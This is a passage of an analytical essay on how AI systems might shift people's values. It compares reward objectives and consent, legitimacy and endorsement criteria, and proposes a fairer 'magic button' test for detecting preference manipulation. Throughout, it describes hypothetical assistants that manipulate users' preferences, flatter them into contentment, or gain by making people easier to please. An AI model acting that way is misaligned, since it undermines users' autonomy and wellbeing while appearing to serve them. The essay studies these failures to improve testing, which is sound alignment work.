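Initial reward can lead an AI to keep a person in a life he no longer values, although it looks safer and resembles the fixed preference in an assistance game. Suppose Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but the life would make him miserable. An AI that serves his initial ambition encourages him to become a poet and then to remain one, even though by then he rates each further step −10. Natural shifts reward leads to the same advice, because Derek would have kept his ambition if the AI had left him alone.

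Natural shifts reward suits the listener better. Suppose his AI must choose next year's music now, and each song scores 1 if he likes its genre by then and 0 if he doesn't. Left alone, he has a 70 per cent chance of preferring folk. Under real-time reward, each folk song is worth an expected 0.7, and pressing a button that made him certain to prefer folk would raise this to 1.0. Under natural shifts reward, each folk song is worth 0.7 with or without the button, so the AI gains nothing by pressing it. But if the listener were drifting towards something that harmed him, the AI would supply that too.

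ParetoUD, one of the researchers' own proposals, permits a plan only if every self the person could become rates it at least as highly as inaction. Among the permitted plans, it chooses one where switching to another could make things better for one self only by making them worse for another. This works for Taylor, who is stuck between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher. Her stuck self, the cook and the teacher all prefer either career to staying stuck, so the AI may encourage either. It doesn't help Diana, because her tired self objects to the nudges. The addict's craving self could likewise veto the cure.

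The model can also represent the addict's wish only indirectly. He wants to change from one set of preferences to another, but these reward functions score the AI's actions and what happens in the world, not the change itself. Carroll and colleagues suggest letting people rate such changes directly.

### Consent before the change

Consent seems to separate the addict from the flagger's teachers, since he asked for the change and they didn't. But people may later withdraw their consent. Carroll and colleagues' paper opens with an example in which Alice asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. She later tells it to forget all that and order fast food. If the assistant must follow her first request, she can never change her mind, but if it must follow the second, an addict can't ask for help that outlasts his next craving.

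The most serious objection is that people may be unable to understand what they are agreeing to. *Can AI be Consentful?* (2025) describes one version of this as the "autonomy trap", in which people exercise self-determination by agreeing to an AI system's use of their data, but this can reduce their later self-determination in ways nobody can appreciate when they agree. A brain-rewriting button makes the trap worse because it could also remove their wish to withdraw consent.

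The pupil has a related problem because she doesn't yet know what loving music is like, and the experience would change how she values it. Philosophers call such experiences transformative. Villiger (2026), in *AI-assisted rational decision-making*, argues that even an AI that had studied thousands of music lovers could not make her choice rational. He holds that if she can't know even in principle which option has the higher expected value, the AI can't give her that knowledge.

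The philosopher Richard Pettigrew is more hopeful. In Carroll and colleagues' summary, he proposes that people facing such a choice take a weighted average of the utilities of their different selves. Give tired Diana's ratings a weight of *w* and energised Diana's a weight of 1 − *w*. Ten days of nudging then beat ten days of inaction when

1,000 − 2,000*w* > 1,100*w* − 1,000

which is true when *w* is below about 0.65. The sum doesn't say what *w* should be, and tired Diana might select a different weight from energised Diana. Carroll and colleagues add that a person who chose new weights at every decision could end up with inconsistent plans.

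Requiring consent also protects nobody if the AI can make people consent. A button that first made people ask to have their values rewritten would meet the requirement.

### The way the change comes about

Another approach is to judge a change in values by how it happened rather than by whether the new values are good. In *Premise one*, Nora Ammann (2023) argues that human values are malleable. The post is part of *The Value Change Problem*, a sequence that argues AI systems should neither cause illegitimate value change nor prevent the legitimate kind.

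Ammann gives three examples of people who end up with the same love of jazz. Daniel is bored by it but suspects he is missing something, so he spends weeks listening closely and going to concerts. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses drugs and coercive persuasion on its members. Finley watches the jazz videos that a recommender system keeps serving. Daniel's change seems legitimate, Elsa's doesn't, and Finley's falls somewhere in between. Ammann provisionally explains the difference by how far each person directed the change themselves and could have slowed, stopped or redirected it.

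On this account, the pupil should have lessons, because she can drop them, but her teacher shouldn't press the button, because it works at once. The objection to pressing it holds even if music is certainly valuable.

The addict is a harder case for this account, because he may want a change that he can't stop halfway. A commenter on the sequence compares such changes to crossing a hanging bridge on which it is dangerous to stop. Ammann grants this point and accepts that insisting on legitimacy means missing some good changes. The requirement would rule out even a button that made everyone in the world peaceful, unless people had some way to back out. Ammann would still keep the requirement, because abandoning it could lead to something much worse.

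*The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* (2025) sets a narrower standard. It finds only one general model for changing people's views while preserving their autonomy, which is philosophical inquiry of the kind Socrates practised. Rhetoric aims to convince an audience whether or not this helps anyone find the truth. But argument seems a poor way to lose a craving or develop an ear for music. Inquiry can also be hard to tell from rhetoric while it is happening, since Hackenburg and colleagues found that a false claim can be as persuasive as a true one.

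*Constructive Alignment* (2026) offers a criterion that is easier to measure. It compares the preferences a person is expected to have under the AI's policy with those expected under a reference policy, and limits both the total difference and how fast it grows. If the listener has a 70 per cent chance of preferring folk under the reference policy and a 90 per cent chance with the AI, the difference is 20 percentage points. But the size and speed of a change are poor guides to whether it is good. Erasing the addict's craving would be a large and sudden change, while patient flattery might stay within both limits.

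### Endorsement after the change

A tester could also wait and ask people whether they are glad they changed. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which examines real conversations with language models, includes later regret in its rubric for "value distortion". One sign is a user describing being "talked into" a moral position by the AI. The user must also connect the regret to the AI's influence, and raters are to answer "Unknown" or "No" if that link is unclear.

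That caution avoids blaming the AI for regrets it didn't cause, but it also means that the most successful manipulation isn't counted, because it leaves the person with no regrets. In a later part of Alice's story, her assistant has learned that soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than encouraging her to eat well. Alice ends up eating badly and feeling content, and she endorses what the assistant did, though it would have horrified her when she first asked for help.

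A sufficiently powerful button can make people endorse the new value it gives them, so their endorsement shows only that the button worked. This is why final reward did so badly in the comparison of objectives. Carroll and colleagues see a similarity to ordinary training on human feedback, in which raters judge an answer after reading it, when it may already have changed their minds. Regret is still useful evidence that something went wrong, though a lack of regret is only weak evidence against it.

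An AI that served people's considered values might avoid this difficulty, because the button can't rewrite a self that exists only in theory. One proposal is to serve what people would want if they knew more and thought faster. But nobody can reach that state and report back, so someone has to decide what the idealised person would say. Ammann also doubts that each person has a single coherent idealised self.

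### Losing control to a faithful assistant

An AI could satisfy people's intentions, tell them the truth and never coerce them, and still leave them with less control over their lives. Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023), in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, argue that optimisation tends to produce this result. People's intentions come partly from outside influences, and AI systems are becoming one of them. An AI that maximises how well it fulfils intentions can either serve people better or change what they intend, and people who want fewer things are easier to serve. This can happen even if the AI doesn't seek power. People might not notice the loss, because they can still feel in control after losing it.

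In simulations, the AI could change human values drastically even when its influence was ten to a hundred times weaker than other influences. One way this could happen is through steady pressure in one direction. Suppose other influences push a taste up or down by 1 point at random each day, while the AI pushes it up by 0.05 points every day. After 1,600 days, the random pushes will typically have moved the taste about 40 points up or down, and the AI will have moved it up 80 points. The simulations used simple environments, so they show that such drastic change is possible, but not how likely it is with real assistants.

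People may want to keep control of their lives, but Mitelut and colleagues argue that aligning an AI with people's intentions protects that control too weakly if those intentions can shift. They want AI systems to treat preserving human agency as a separate goal, and they suggest fixed limits on how far a system may influence values. However, they expect that AI systems, rather than people, will increasingly have to judge what preserves agency. A system would then be judging its own influence on people's values.

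This kind of loss is easy to miss with the magic-button test, which involves one dramatic change. An assistant might gain almost nothing from any single nudge but a great deal from several years of them, so a tester would have to measure the gain from the whole series.

### What a fairer test would specify

To allow for legitimate change, the tester could compare two buttons. Suppose the craving makes up only half of the addict's unmet wants, and the other half is an ambition to write a great novel, which his AI can't help with. Erasing either would raise the share of his wants that the AI meets from 70 to about 82 per cent. An AI that maximises this share gains 0.12 from either button. An AI that serves his request gains by erasing the craving but loses by erasing the ambition. A gain from erasing the craving therefore doesn't prove corruption, but an equal gain from erasing the ambition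 suggests the AI gains from making him easier to please.

To find out where the request came from, the tester also has to establish when the person made it and what state they were in, then run the test again on a button that writes the request. The order-taking drone would gain from such a button whenever it could write an easy order, so a customer's request couldn't excuse what the drone did next.

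The description of the button has to include how long the change takes and whether the person can stop or reverse it. It also needs a baseline, meaning what the person would have become without the AI. A baseline is hard to define for a recommender system, because it has to show people something and anything it shows will influence them. The tester also has to state whose values they use to score the result. Reporting a separate figure for each self, as in Diana's table, would at least make that choice visible.

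Negative results need the same scrutiny. Going by tired Diana's ratings, the trainer would give up as much as 1,100 to avoid nudging her for ten days, and under the original test this would count in the trainer's favour. An AI that would give something up to keep the addict craving would also pass. A revised test would have to fail any AI that gains by preventing a change the person has a right to make.
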